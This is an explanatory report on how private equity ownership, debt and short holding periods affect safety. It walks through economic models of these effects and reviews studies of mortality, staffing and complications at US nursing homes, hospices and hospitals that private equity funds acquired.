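# Private Equity, Investor Horizons and Safety: Evidence from Other Industries and Its Bearing on AI Developers

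## How owners and lenders can affect safety

A company's owners decide, directly or through the managers they appoint, how much it spends on preventing accidents. Economists have long asked whether some kinds of owner spend too little on safety, and much of the recent evidence concerns private equity funds, which raise money from investors, buy control of companies and aim to sell them within several years. The findings conflict. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) estimated that private equity ownership of US nursing homes raised deaths among patients by 11%, while *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injury rates fell by 11.1 to 15.0% after private equity bought publicly traded companies.

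Economists had reasons to expect either result well before anyone had the data. This section first describes who the owners are, then explains most of those reasons with a couple of small worked examples.

### Who owns the company and who runs it

A private equity firm such as Blackstone, Carlyle or KKR sets up a fund. Pension funds, endowments, insurers and wealthy individuals supply nearly all the money but have little say in what the fund buys. The firm customarily puts in at least 1%, charges a yearly fee and keeps a share of the profits, almost always 20%. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*, explain that a fund usually lasts ten years, with up to three more if needed. Its managers have about five years to buy companies and the remaining time to sell them and return the money, so the fund buys each company with a deadline for selling it. In deals up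 to mid-2007, the median holding period was roughly six years, and only 12% of deals ended within two years. However, many funds sell to other funds, and the median company was still owned by private equity nine years after the original purchase.

A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Thousands of people and institutions may hold them, and usually no single holder has enough votes to control the company. Shareholders elect a board, which appoints managers to run the company, and the managers watch the share price as they do so.

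In growth financing, a company sells new shares to pay for expansion, often before it makes a profit. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, typically do not obtain majority control, so founders can keep running the company. Growth investors' money goes into the company, whereas most of the money in a buyout goes to the sellers.

### A buyout in numbers

A leveraged buyout is the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money that the company itself must repay. Kaplan and Strömberg put the borrowed share at 60 to 90% of the price.

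Suppose a fund buys a firm for $100m, using $30m of its investors' money (the equity) and $70m of debt. If it later sells the firm for $130m with the debt unchanged, the lenders get their $70m and the fund keeps $60m, twice what it put in. Someone who had paid the whole price in cash would have made 30%. If the firm fetches only $70m, the lenders take all of it and the fund has lost everything, where the cash buyer would have lost 30%. (This ignores interest, fees and taxes.)

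If the company's value falls below $70m, the lenders bear each further dollar of loss. The fund can lose only its $30m because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the harm. The private equity firm that manages the fund risks even less relative to its possible gain. If this were the fund's only deal and the firm had put in 1% of the equity, it would risk $0.3m of its own money and collect a profit share of about $6m on the good outcome. The firm also risks its reputation, since a firm that loses its investors' money will struggle to raise its next fund.

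### When the owner cannot pay for the accident

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $500m of harm. A programme of inspections and training costs $2m a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%. The programme is worth having because it reduces expected harm by $2.5m a year, from $5m to $2.5m. Suppose also that courts make the owner pay for the harm, up to the value of the owner's assets.

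A safety programme that costs $2m a year and cuts the annual odds of an accident from 1% to 0.5% is worthwhile for an owner with $500m to lose, because it reduces expected losses by $2.5m a year. An owner who can lose only $200m declines it, because it saves that owner only $1m a year. The break-even point is $400m at stake. Borrowing can move a plant's owner below that point without any change in how the plant operates. A company worth $600m with no debt has good reason to run the programme, but a fund that buys it with $200m of equity and $400m of debt has only the $200m at risk.

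Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this problem for anyone whose assets are less than the harm they might cause. ("Judgment proof" is the legal term for a defendant who cannot pay.) He showed that under strict liability, where the injurer pays whenever an accident happens, care rises with assets, and an injurer with few enough assets takes no care. Owners who could not pay for all the harm also take on activities they should avoid. The $200m owner counts only $2m a year in expected accident costs when the true figure is $5m, so it will keep open a plant that earns $3m a year.

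The owner's incentive to run the programme depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if it skimped on care. Running the programme therefore removes all of its liability, and any owner with more than $200m at stake would do so. This requires a court that can tell afterwards whether the programme was real.

Compulsory insurance can make owners less careful than they would be without it if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. An insurer that can observe inspections will charge less to owners who carry them out, so those owners face something close to the true cost of carelessness. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200m that must carry $1bn of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it might skip inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own $200m were at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability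 insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

### When the benefit goes to the lenders

Debt can discourage a company from spending on maintenance, even though lenders have reason to insist on it because they also lose money when a plant blows up. Myers (1976) explained why in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. If a company may not be able to repay its debts in full, part of the gain from any new spending goes to its lenders, while the shareholders bear the cost.

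In his simplest case, the company has no other assets and owes P, due later. It can make an investment that costs I and produces something worth V. The investment is worth making whenever V is greater than I, but shareholders who pay for it end up with V − P, so they go ahead only if V is greater than I + P. Suppose the company owes $8m, and its plant is worth $15m with a $10m repair and nothing without the repair. The repair would create $5m of value, but the shareholders would pay $10m and keep $7m, so they don't make it, and the lenders get nothing either.

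Economists use the term debt overhang for cases where shareholders refuse to fund worthwhile spending because too much of the benefit would go to lenders. Myers includes maintenance, recruitment and training in the spending it can reduce. The problem arises when the debt falls due after the company must decide whether to spend. If the debt falls due first and the shareholders will not repay it, the lenders take over the company and make the repair themselves. Myers thought that a clause obliging the company to make every worthwhile investment would not help much, and remarked that no sane lawyer would draft a duty to "abstain from suboptimal decisions." Limited liability means nobody can force shareholders to put in more money, and managers, who usually estimate what a repair is worth, can find reasons to make the estimate low.

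### When the owner sells before the benefit arrives

Even if the chemical plant's owner had enough money that limited liability no longer mattered, it could still decline the programme because it will sell in five years. The programme takes three years to have any effect, and over the five years it costs $10m and saves $5m. If buyers cannot tell whether a plant has the programme, the sale price is the same either way, and the owner would lose $5m by adopting it. The owner would have to keep the plant for fifteen years to break even, and longer with interest.

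If the buyer can see the programme, the five-year owner will run it after all. By the time of the sale, the three-year wait is over, and each further year of the programme saves $2.5m and costs $2m. At an interest rate of 5%, that net saving of $0.5m a year, continued indefinitely, is worth $10m. A buyer who could start the same programme from scratch would pay less for the existing one, about $7m, but either sum more than covers the seller's shortfall.

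The same reasoning applies to shareholders who trade quickly. According to *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, even those with the shortest holding periods gain from long-term investment once the share price reflects it. Short holding periods are harmful only when combined with another problem, such as spending that buyers cannot see or share prices that swing because of trades unrelated to the company's prospects.

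Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, built the hidden-spending case into a model of short-termism, the habit of giving up larger later gains to improve results that investors see soon. Investors use this year's profit to forecast later ones. Managers who care about today's share price can raise this year's profit by cutting spending that outsiders cannot separate from ordinary running costs. Investors know this and discount reported profits accordingly, so the cuts fool nobody. Yet a manager who stopped cutting would suffer for it, because investors would apply the same discount to an honest figure. Managers keep going until an extra dollar of profit today costs c′ dollars of profit next year, where

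c′ = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at the current price, and α is the weight that investors put on this year's profit in their forecasts. If r is 10% and π is zero, c′ is 1.10 and managers turn down no worthwhile spending. If π rises to just 5% and α is one half, c′ is about 1.45, so managers turn down hidden spending that would return as much as 45%.

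A new factory is fairly safe from such cuts because anyone can see it, but training and extra inspections are much easier to cut unnoticed. Start-ups should face less of this pressure, because their current profits are a poor guide to their future and α is close to zero. Stein reports that analysts of such firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. But π also reflects the need to raise money by issuing new shares, which a company that depends on growth financing must do repeatedly.

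### When the contract cannot describe good care

Contracts leave out much of what makes a nursing home or a prison safe. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. A contractor can run a prison with fewer or cheaper guards without breaching the contract, and keeps all the savings while other people bear the loss of safety. Improving quality is less profitable because the contractor gets nothing until the government agrees to a higher price, and in the model the two sides then split the gain equally. The contractor still has a stronger incentive than a government employee both to cut costs and to improve quality. Quality can therefore be higher or lower than under public ownership, but contractors typically cut costs too far.

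Hart and colleagues compare private with public provision, so applying their model to two kinds of private owner is a stretch. The extension is natural, though, because an owner under more pressure to make money should cut costs more. They also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. They admit that failing to train prison guards could be an exception, and for safety that exception may matter most.

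### The case for concentrated owners

The economist Michael Jensen drew nearly the opposite conclusion about debt and buyouts. He worried about managers who spent shareholders' money on excessive growth and diversification, so he counted on debt and takeovers to stop them (Ma and Shleifer 2025). By 1989 he was arguing that the listed company had "outlived its usefulness in many sectors of the economy" (quoted in ProMarket).

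His argument depends on owners watching the company closely. A private equity fund owns most of the company, controls the board and can dismiss the managers. In one sample of large British buyouts that Kaplan and Strömberg cite, boards held twelve formal meetings a year and replaced a third of chief executives within the first 100 days. Managers own a large stake that they cannot sell until the fund sells, so they gain little from making a single quarter's results look better. Such an owner may notice a dangerous plant sooner than many small shareholders would, and may be more willing to pay for repairs.

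Company accounts do not show whether buyouts cut waste or useful investment. After US buyouts of listed companies in the 1980s, cash flow rose by roughly 40% relative to sales while capital spending fell. Jensen's side interprets this as the removal of waste. Stein replied that companies probably cut some good projects too, and that abandoning a hidden investment would also raise profit margins. There is some evidence against Stein's view. Kaplan and Strömberg report that companies that file patents show no meaningful decline in patenting after a buyout, and that other inventors cite the later patents more often. However, patenting is only weak evidence about safety.

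An owner also needs evidence to monitor safety. A board can count sprains and cuts, which happen every year. It has far less evidence about process safety, the engineering term for preventing rare large accidents such as explosions. Over a six-year holding period, the chemical plant has a 94% chance of no accident without the programme and a 97% chance with it, so the fund would nearly always see a clean record either way.

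### How researchers separate the owner from the firm

Researchers have to compare firms to find out which effects are larger in practice, but simple comparisons mislead because of what economists call selection. A fund may choose to buy factories that were already getting safer, or a nursing home may admit healthier patients after a sale.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change at firms that got a new owner with the change at similar firms that did not. If injuries fall from 8 to 6 per 100 workers at factories that a fund bought, and from 8 to 7 at similar factories that nobody bought, the estimated effect of the buyout is a reduction of 1 injury per 100 workers. Cohn and colleagues use this method, comparing bought workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. The method assumes that injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the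 buyouts, which nobody can check directly.

An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by changing who is exposed to an owner. Distance to a nursing home might be one. People tend to pick a home nearby, so some end up with a private equity owner because of where they live. Comparing them with people who live closer to other homes isolates the owner's effect if their address has no other bearing on how long they survive, which is a strong assumption. The estimate also covers only people whose choice of home the instrument changed, and the same limit applies to the 11% that Gupta and colleagues report for nursing homes.

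## Nursing homes bought by private equity

Nursing homes resemble the contractors in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, because the government pays for most of the care and its payments do not depend on quality. American homes get about 75% of their revenue from Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65, covers short-term care after a hospital stay and pays roughly $515 a day. Medicaid, for people on low incomes, pays about $209 a day and covers most days of long-term residents' care. Many patients are too ill or confused to compare homes, and several studies have found that published quality ratings barely affect where patients go. An owner who cuts care therefore risks little revenue, at least for a while.

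Private equity funds owned less than 1% of US nursing homes in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*, a 2021 digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The most detailed evidence on what happened after these acquisitions comes from Gupta and colleagues, who issued a working paper in 2021, revised it in 2023 and published it in a finance journal in 2024.

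### Which homes and which patients

The study covers about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The patient records include only the first short stay of each of 4.2 million Medicare patients who arrived from hospital. The main outcome is death during the stay or in the 90 days after it, and about 18% of patients died in that period. The sample excludes non-profit homes, so every result compares private equity with other for-profit owners.

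The funds favoured homes in cities, homes that already belonged to chains, and homes with poor government ratings. To avoid blaming the funds for problems they inherited, Gupta and colleagues use a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes at the homes the funds bought with changes at other for-profit homes in the same region and year. Deaths were not already rising at the purchased homes before the funds took over. The results cover only homes that funds chose to buy, and other homes might have fared differently under private equity ownership.

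After a buyout, the share of new patients with dementia fell by 1.6 percentage points, from about 17%, and new patients needed slightly less help with washing, dressing and other daily tasks. Medicare paid nursing homes more for providing physical therapy, so patients well enough to exercise were more profitable.

Healthier patients should die less often, which would hide any harm from worse care. Even after adjusting for age, sex and 17 categories of disease, the difference-in-differences estimate is that the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of its average. If the new patients were healthier in ways that medical records don't capture, this estimate is too low.

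### Distance as an instrument

Gupta and colleagues deal with the unrecorded differences by using distance to a home as their instrument. Half the patients went to a home within 4.8 miles, and about a third went to the closest one.

The researchers measure how far each patient lives from the nearest private equity home and subtract the distance to the nearest other home. A patient who lives 2 miles from the private equity home and 5 miles from the other scores −3, while one who lives 12 miles from the first and 4 from the second scores 8. They use this score to predict each patient's chance of entering a private equity home. Then they test whether deaths rise with the predicted chance, ignoring which home the patient actually chose. In symbols, the two steps are

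PE = α_j + α_rt + ζ₁D + ζ₂D² + patient controls + error

death = α_j + α_rt + φ × (predicted PE) + patient controls + error

D is the distance score. α_j accounts for anything constant about home j, and α_rt accounts for anything common to region r in year t. φ is the effect of private equity ownership on the chance of death.

Among the half of patients with the lower scores (the nearer half), 24% went to a private equity home, against 4% of the other half. The two halves had almost the same average age and much the same illnesses. As a simplified example, suppose that deaths were 0.4 percentage points more common in the nearer half. An extra 20 patients in every 100 went to private equity homes because of distance, so those 20 must account for the extra 0.4 deaths per 100 patients. That is 2 extra deaths for every 100 patients who went to a private equity home because of distance.

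The estimate is 1.95 percentage points, or 11% of the average death rate. It is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.3 points. More than half the homes came from five deals, and allowing for similar results among homes in the same deal widens the interval to roughly 0.2 to 3.7 points.

Gupta and colleagues ran several checks on whether living near a private equity home is linked to death for reasons other than being treated in one. They repeated the analysis as if the buyouts had happened years earlier and found almost no effect. They also looked at patients who lived so far from a private equity home that a few miles more or less should not have changed their choice. Distance did not predict deaths among these patients.

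Another of their checks is less reassuring. If distance sorts patients effectively at random, adjusting for their recorded health and background should make little difference, but without that adjustment the estimate rises from 1.95 to 2.85 points. The researchers count this as stable because the difference is within two standard errors, but that is a lenient standard for two estimates from the same patients. Recorded differences between near and far patients evidently account for some of the unadjusted estimate, and unrecorded differences could account for some of the 1.95 points.

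Other checks point the other way. The estimate is 3.3 points without the two largest deals, 4.0 with a narrower definition of the local market, and 4.1 with only the five largest deals. The five chains in those deals were already large and hardly grew afterwards, so the deaths are hard to attribute to small homes being absorbed into big companies. The published 11% is near the bottom of the range of alternatives, but the range is too wide for the exact figure to be reliable.

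### Whose risk rose by 11%

The 11% is a relative increase, from about 18 deaths per 100 patients to about 20. It applies to older people recovering from a hospital stay, not to the long-term residents who fill most of the beds. Strictly, it covers only patients whose choice of home depended on distance. These patients may be unusually vulnerable, since they or their families did not travel farther for a better home.

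Gupta and colleagues estimated marginal treatment effects to find out whether other patients face the same risk. Two patients with identical records can differ in their "resistance" to private equity homes, for reasons that the records do not contain. A patient who lives next door to a private equity home but goes elsewhere has more resistance than one who enters a private equity home far away.

The method estimates the effect at each level of resistance from how deaths change as the predicted chance of entry rises. When that chance goes from 10% to 11%, the additional people who enter are fairly willing, but by the step from 80% to 81% the willing have already entered and the additional people are reluctant. The change in deaths at each step is therefore the effect on the kind of patient persuaded to enter at that step. To fill in the whole curve, the researchers assume that the effect changes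 in a straight line with resistance, with the same slope for every home and region. The effect also falls as resistance rises when they use more flexible curves.

Deaths rose most among the patients least resistant to entering a private equity home, while the most resistant did slightly better there than elsewhere. The average effect is 2.3 points across all patients in the sample, close to the original estimate, and 3.5 points for those who went to private equity homes. For those who went elsewhere, it would have been 1.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. One reading is that families who know something about the local homes avoid the bad ones, while patients who know little end up in them.

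The estimate of 3.5 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the plain estimate of 0.3. If both are right, patients at the purchased homes must have been about 3 points less likely to die than their records suggested. That would be a large unrecorded difference in health, given how little the recorded measures changed. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true figure may well be between them.

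### The estimated death toll

The first version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), estimated in its abstract that private equity ownership led to 20,150 deaths over twelve years. Gupta and colleagues calculated that total by applying their estimate at the time, a 1.7-percentage-point increase in mortality, to everyone who had stayed in a private equity home. In the published abstract, they give no total and conclude that private equity has "nuanced effects with adverse outcomes for a subset of patients."

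The 2023 revision drops the estimated number of deaths from its abstract without giving a reason, but its main text contains a higher total, about 22,500. Caution would be a good reason to drop it, because the total assumes that an effect measured on patients who choose by distance holds for all 1.18 million patients, about twice the number of private equity patients in the sample. The plain estimate of 0.3 percentage points would imply only about 3,500 deaths. A range from 3,500 to 22,500 is a fairer summary than either figure alone, though it still leaves out the statistical uncertainty.

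### Staffing, ratings and daily care

The rise in deaths is more credible if there are also signs of worse care. After buyouts, nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the feeding, moving and cleaning, together worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, or five minutes less a day. Registered nurses, who plan treatment and supervise, worked about 10% more, or two and a half minutes more a day per patient. Their hours are harder to cut because regulators watch registered nurse staffing closely and a home needs registered nurses to qualify for Medicare payments.

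The deaths roughly fit this pattern. In relative terms, mortality rose by 14% among patients with few recorded illnesses and by about 8% among the sickest, although the second figure is not statistically significant. Healthier patients depend more on help getting to the toilet and having their room cleaned, while the sickest have medical needs that registered nurses look after. The estimated rise was especially large among patients who later went to hospital with an injury or infection.

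The staffing cut of five minutes a day explains only a small part of the increase in deaths. Gupta and colleagues use an estimate from California, where the state had raised minimum staffing, to calculate that the cut would raise deaths by about 0.25 points, roughly an eighth of the 1.95-point increase. In the 2021 version of the paper, they could account for about a third of the effect by also counting a 50% rise in the use of antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to sedate patients and which raise the risk of death in the elderly. The revised paper has no estimate for those drugs, and most of the increase in deaths, if it is real, has no measured cause.

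Inspectors found worse compliance with rules on matters such as drug storage and disinfection. The government's rating for compliance fell by 0.08 of a star on a five-star scale, entirely because of homes that relied heavily on Medicare revenue. Atul Gupta told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that leaving deaths out of the ratings was "a glaring omission." He suggested that Medicare tie nursing home payments to results, as it already does for hospitals.

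The evidence of harm to patients' condition is more mixed. In the plain comparison, loss of mobility became 6% more common after buyouts, pressure ulcers 8.5% and worsening pain 10.5%. With the distance instrument, the increase in lost mobility shrank to 3% and was only marginally significant. The increase in worsening pain was 8% but could be due to chance, and the effect on ulcers disappeared.

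Private equity homes also kept some patients longer. Their patients were 4 percentage points more likely to stay beyond 15 days, but no more likely to stay much beyond 35 days. Medicare pays the full cost for the first 20 days and less after that. The average bill rose by 8%.

### Interest, rent and fees

Nursing homes typically report profit margins of 1 to 2%, which makes them an odd target for investors who want high returns quickly. Reported net income did not change after the buyouts. The costs that changed were connected with the way funds make money. Interest payments rose by 224%, rent by 77% and management fees by 5.7%. Most homes seem to have entered nothing under these headings in their cost reports, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. NBER reports that cash on hand also fell by 38% in the data for the 2021 version, which leaves less for an emergency.

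HCR ManorCare, one of the largest chains, shows how the rent arises. The Carlyle Group bought it in 2007 for about $6.3bn, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later, Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1bn, nearly the whole purchase price, and ManorCare began paying rent on homes it had owned. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care deteriorated after that sale. By 2018 the chain could not pay its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy. Carlyle sold its stake to the landlord.

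The investor can also sell the buildings to another company it owns. Suppose a home earns $1m a year before rent, and a fair rent for its building is $500,000. If the investor sets the rent at $900,000, the home reports a profit of $100,000 instead of $500,000. The investor still collects the full $1m, but $400,000 of profit appears in the home's accounts as a cost. Management fees can hide profit in the same way.

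Such related-party payments make low reported profits poor evidence that an owner cannot afford more staff. They can also worsen the problem Shavell described, because the company that cares for the patients no longer owns the building and has little for a court to seize if it harms them. Gupta and colleagues report how much rent and fees rose, but not how much of the money went to companies under the same owner or whether the prices were fair. The unchanged net income therefore does not show how much the funds earned.

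### Debt and deadlines

The study offers some evidence that financial strain leads to staffing cuts after a buyout. Staffing fell most at homes that already had large liabilities before the buyout. For a home with no liabilities, the estimates imply that a buyout would add about three minutes of staff time per patient each day. The predicted change turns negative at about $50,000 of liabilities per bed, and at $200,000 per bed the loss is more than eight minutes. The researchers measured liabilities beforehand, so these results are not direct evidence about the debt that the buyout itself added.

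The evidence on deadlines is weaker. If short horizons cause harm, homes bought late in a fund's ten-year life should fare worse, because the fund has less time to sell them. Ratings and staffing fell somewhat more at homes bought by older funds, but the difference could be due to chance. As Gupta and colleagues point out, even a young fund expects to sell sooner than most other owners, so a comparison among funds may miss the effect.

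About half the funds specialised in healthcare, and the declines in ratings and staffing came mainly from the homes these specialists owned, so inexperience does not explain the results. The specialists may have run their homes more efficiently, as Jensen would have expected, but they cut costs partly by reducing nursing hours.

### Studies that found less harm

The closest challenge is *Private equity ownership and nursing home quality* (Huang and Bowblis, 2018), which followed long-stay residents in 691 for-profit homes in Ohio from 2005 to 2010 and used the same kind of distance instrument. It found no deterioration across 17 measures of quality over four to five years of private equity ownership.

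The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Huang and Bowblis did not study deaths and the private equity homes in their sample came from five chains in one state, Ohio. Their residents also differed from short-stay Medicare patients, who bring in more than twice as much money per day and leave within weeks. Selection also seems to have biased simple comparisons in opposite directions. In Ohio it made private equity homes look worse than they were, and for short-stay patients nationally it made them look better.

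*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) also studied long-stay residents but reached a less favourable result. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare 302 homes that private equity firms acquired with 9,562 other for-profit homes across the country. After the acquisitions, residents made more emergency visits, their care cost more, and they went to hospital more often for conditions that good routine care can usually control. If private equity homes elsewhere also attracted frailer long-term residents, as the Ohio results suggest, that could explain some of the increase.

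Local competition may explain part of the variation. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2020), whose results Gupta and colleagues summarise, found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it where a few homes dominated. An owner has more reason to hire when patients can easily go elsewhere. Even if patients ignore quality ratings, their families and the hospitals that refer them may notice when a home is understaffed.

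Two American studies, one by Braun and colleagues and one by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, found that private equity homes coped with COVID-19 as well as other homes or better, even though the pandemic should have revealed the weaknesses of homes with few staff and little cash. These results count against the view that private equity makes homes worse at everything. They are weaker evidence against the rise in deaths that Gupta and colleagues found, because private equity homes may have been in places where the virus spread differently, and Gupta and colleagues had no patient records from the period to check.

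These findings come from a small literature. *Care or Profit?*, a systematic review by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), started with 343 articles and found only 12 American studies from 2000 to 2024 that met its criteria. The finding about deaths comes from one research team using one instrumental variable. It is the best evidence available on short-stay patients and makes some increase in deaths more likely than not, but a second team using a different method would need to confirm the 11% estimate.

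### Hospices

A newer study of hospices supports the finding that private equity changes which patients a provider admits. It appeared in the November 2026 issue of *Health Affairs*, and Hospice News reported its results. A Harvard-led team compared 191 for-profit hospices that private equity firms acquired between 2018 and 2022 with 1,305 similar hospices that they did not acquire, over the two years before and after each purchase.

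Medicare spending rose by $993 per stay, or 5.9%, mostly because patients stayed an average of 6.3 days longer. More patients also left the hospice alive. The weekly number of visits and hours of care did not change significantly, although patients saw social workers less often. The share of patients with dementia rose from 22.6% to 23.8%, but stayed the same at the comparison hospices. Zirui Song, the senior author, thought the hospices had probably shifted towards patients who needed less care.

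Private equity nursing homes admitted fewer people with dementia after a buyout, while private equity hospices admitted more. Payment rules can explain both changes. People with dementia are expensive for nursing homes because they need help with most daily tasks. A hospice receives the same daily payment whatever the patient's diagnosis, so it profits from patients who live longer and need fewer visits. The hospice results cover spending and admissions but don't directly measure whether patients suffered more.

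## Hospitals bought by private equity

Medicare gives hospitals a financial reason to prevent some kinds of harm. It lists conditions that patients should not develop during a stay, including severe pressure ulcers, certain infections and injuries from falls. A hospital cannot charge more because a patient developed one of them, and hospitals with poor records lose part of their Medicare payments. Nursing home owners had less to lose from poor care, so hospitals are a useful test of whether such penalties are enough to prevent harm.

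Counts of hospitals owned by private equity differ, but these hospitals treat many patients. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that hospitals that private equity owned or had once owned accounted for about 11% of discharges from non-government hospitals in 2017.

### Falls and infections

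*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) found that a set of hospital-acquired complications became more common after buyouts. The difference-in-differences study compares 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2010 and 2017 with 259 that they did not buy, matched by region, size, teaching status and type of ownership. It follows them from up to three years before each purchase to three years after. The data cover every stay billed to traditional Medicare, 662,095 at the purchased hospitals and 4.2 million at the others.

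Complications at the purchased hospitals rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays relative to the comparison hospitals (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.2), a 25.4% increase from a starting rate of about 18. Falls rose by 1.9 per 10,000 stays, or 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 1.5 per 10,000 stays, or 37.7%. The purchased hospitals also inserted 16.2% fewer of these lines, so infections per line must have risen by roughly 60%.

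Infections after surgery doubled at the purchased hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 relevant stays, while they fell from 17.5 to 12.6 elsewhere. However, the adjusted difference is too imprecise to rule out chance. The purchased hospitals also started with an unusually low rate, so some of the rise could be a return to normal.

At an average hospital in the sample, the overall increase is roughly one extra complication a year among these patients, so a board that looked only at its own hospital's figures could easily miss it.

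The researchers identified complications from billing codes, which depend on what staff write down. Sepsis patients at the purchased hospitals were younger after the buyouts but had more recorded illnesses, which may mean that the hospitals were recording illnesses more thoroughly. If they also recorded complications more thoroughly, the true increase in complications is smaller than the measured one, although the Medicare penalty gives hospitals a reason not to record more of them.

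### Why deaths in hospital did not rise

The share of patients who died during their stay fell at the purchased hospitals by 0.2 percentage points, from 3.5%. Even if every extra complication had been fatal, together they would have added less than 0.05 points to the death rate, which is probably too small a change for the study to detect.

One possible explanation for the fall in deaths is that the hospitals admitted healthier people. Their Medicare patients became younger and less likely to also qualify for Medicaid, but these changes were tiny (0.1 years of age, for instance). Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics did not change the estimate for deaths, so this explanation works only if the new patients were healthier in ways the records missed. A similar shift may have occurred in maternity care. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal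 Health*, studied 66 purchases and found that the hospitals' share of the Medicaid childbirth market fell by 12%.

Transfers may also help explain the fall in deaths, because a hospital's count excludes patients who die after moving to another hospital. Transfers to other acute hospitals rose by 12.2%, and by 36.2% among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. However, the additional transfers amounted to only 0.3% of stays, so they could explain the whole fall only if about two-thirds of those patients would otherwise have died at the first hospital. Transfers and healthier patients together are a more plausible explanation than either alone.

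Counting deaths up to 30 days after discharge avoids the problem of transfers because it includes patients who died elsewhere. On that measure, the fall shrinks to 0.1 points and could be due to chance. Before the buyouts, 30-day mortality had been trending lower at the purchased hospitals than at the comparison hospitals, and the gap narrowed afterwards. Kannan and colleagues interpret this as a relative increase in deaths. Because mortality trends in the two groups already differed before the buyouts, the mortality results are weaker evidence than the results on complications, where the earlier trends matched.

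### Deaths in emergency departments

In September 2025, Kannan, Bruch, Song and two colleagues published *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They again used traditional Medicare data from 2009 to 2019. They compared about 1 million emergency visits and 121,000 intensive care stays at 49 purchased hospitals with 6.2 million visits and 760,000 stays at 293 matched hospitals.

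Miller reports for Harvard Medical School, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, that emergency department deaths at the acquired hospitals rose by 7 per 10,000 visits relative to the comparison hospitals, or 13% of the starting rate of 52. If half of the million visits came after the buyouts, that would be about 350 additional deaths. Salary spending fell by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, and the number of full-time employees hospital-wide fell by 11.6%.

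These changes are all relative to the comparison hospitals. *Study: Less staff, greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments*, in Medical Economics, reports that the comparison hospitals were adding staff and their emergency deaths were falling. Part of the difference of 7 therefore comes from an improvement that the purchased hospitals didn't share.

The researchers think the staffing cuts are the likely cause. The rise in emergency department deaths is more striking because the purchased hospitals transferred out more patients, particularly sicker ones, which should have reduced those deaths. But some deaths could also have shifted from intensive care to the emergency department. When intensive care has fewer staffed beds, critically ill patients wait longer in the emergency department, and some who would have died in intensive care die while waiting. Fierce Healthcare's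 *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* notes that the study found no significant change in intensive care deaths, but this doesn't rule out a small shift. Counting deaths within 30 days of the emergency visit, wherever they happened, would distinguish the two explanations.

Before the buyouts, the purchased hospitals were in no greater financial distress than the others, and their clinical results were no worse. This is evidence against the argument, often made by defenders of buyouts, that the funds rescue struggling hospitals whose earlier troubles might explain poor results. Zirui Song, the senior author, told Miller that private equity has on average bought the more financially stable hospitals, which can carry more debt.

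The two studies share a lead author, a data source and probably many of the same hospitals, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Studies with neutral or better results

Cerullo and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger sample. They studied Medicare patients at 257 hospitals bought between 2003 and 2015 who arrived through the emergency department with one of five conditions: heart attack, stroke, heart failure, chronic lung disease or pneumonia. After a buyout, the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 1.4 percentage points, a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The death rate for patients with the other four conditions did not change.

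More than half of the purchased hospitals belonged to one chain, HCA, which private equity firms bought in 2006. Among the rest, heart attack deaths fell by 1.1 points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5, so the evidence of improvement depends heavily on HCA. The sample also required three years of data after the purchase, and 11 hospitals closed before then, so some of the worst outcomes are probably missing. Kannan and colleagues left HCA out of their study because the deal came before their data began, and they also regard the chain as unrepresentative.

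Still, heart attack care could plausibly improve, because doctors have clear guidelines that are known to save lives, and a new owner can check whether staff gave the right drug or opened the artery in time. Preventing falls depends more on whether somebody is free to help patients to the bathroom.

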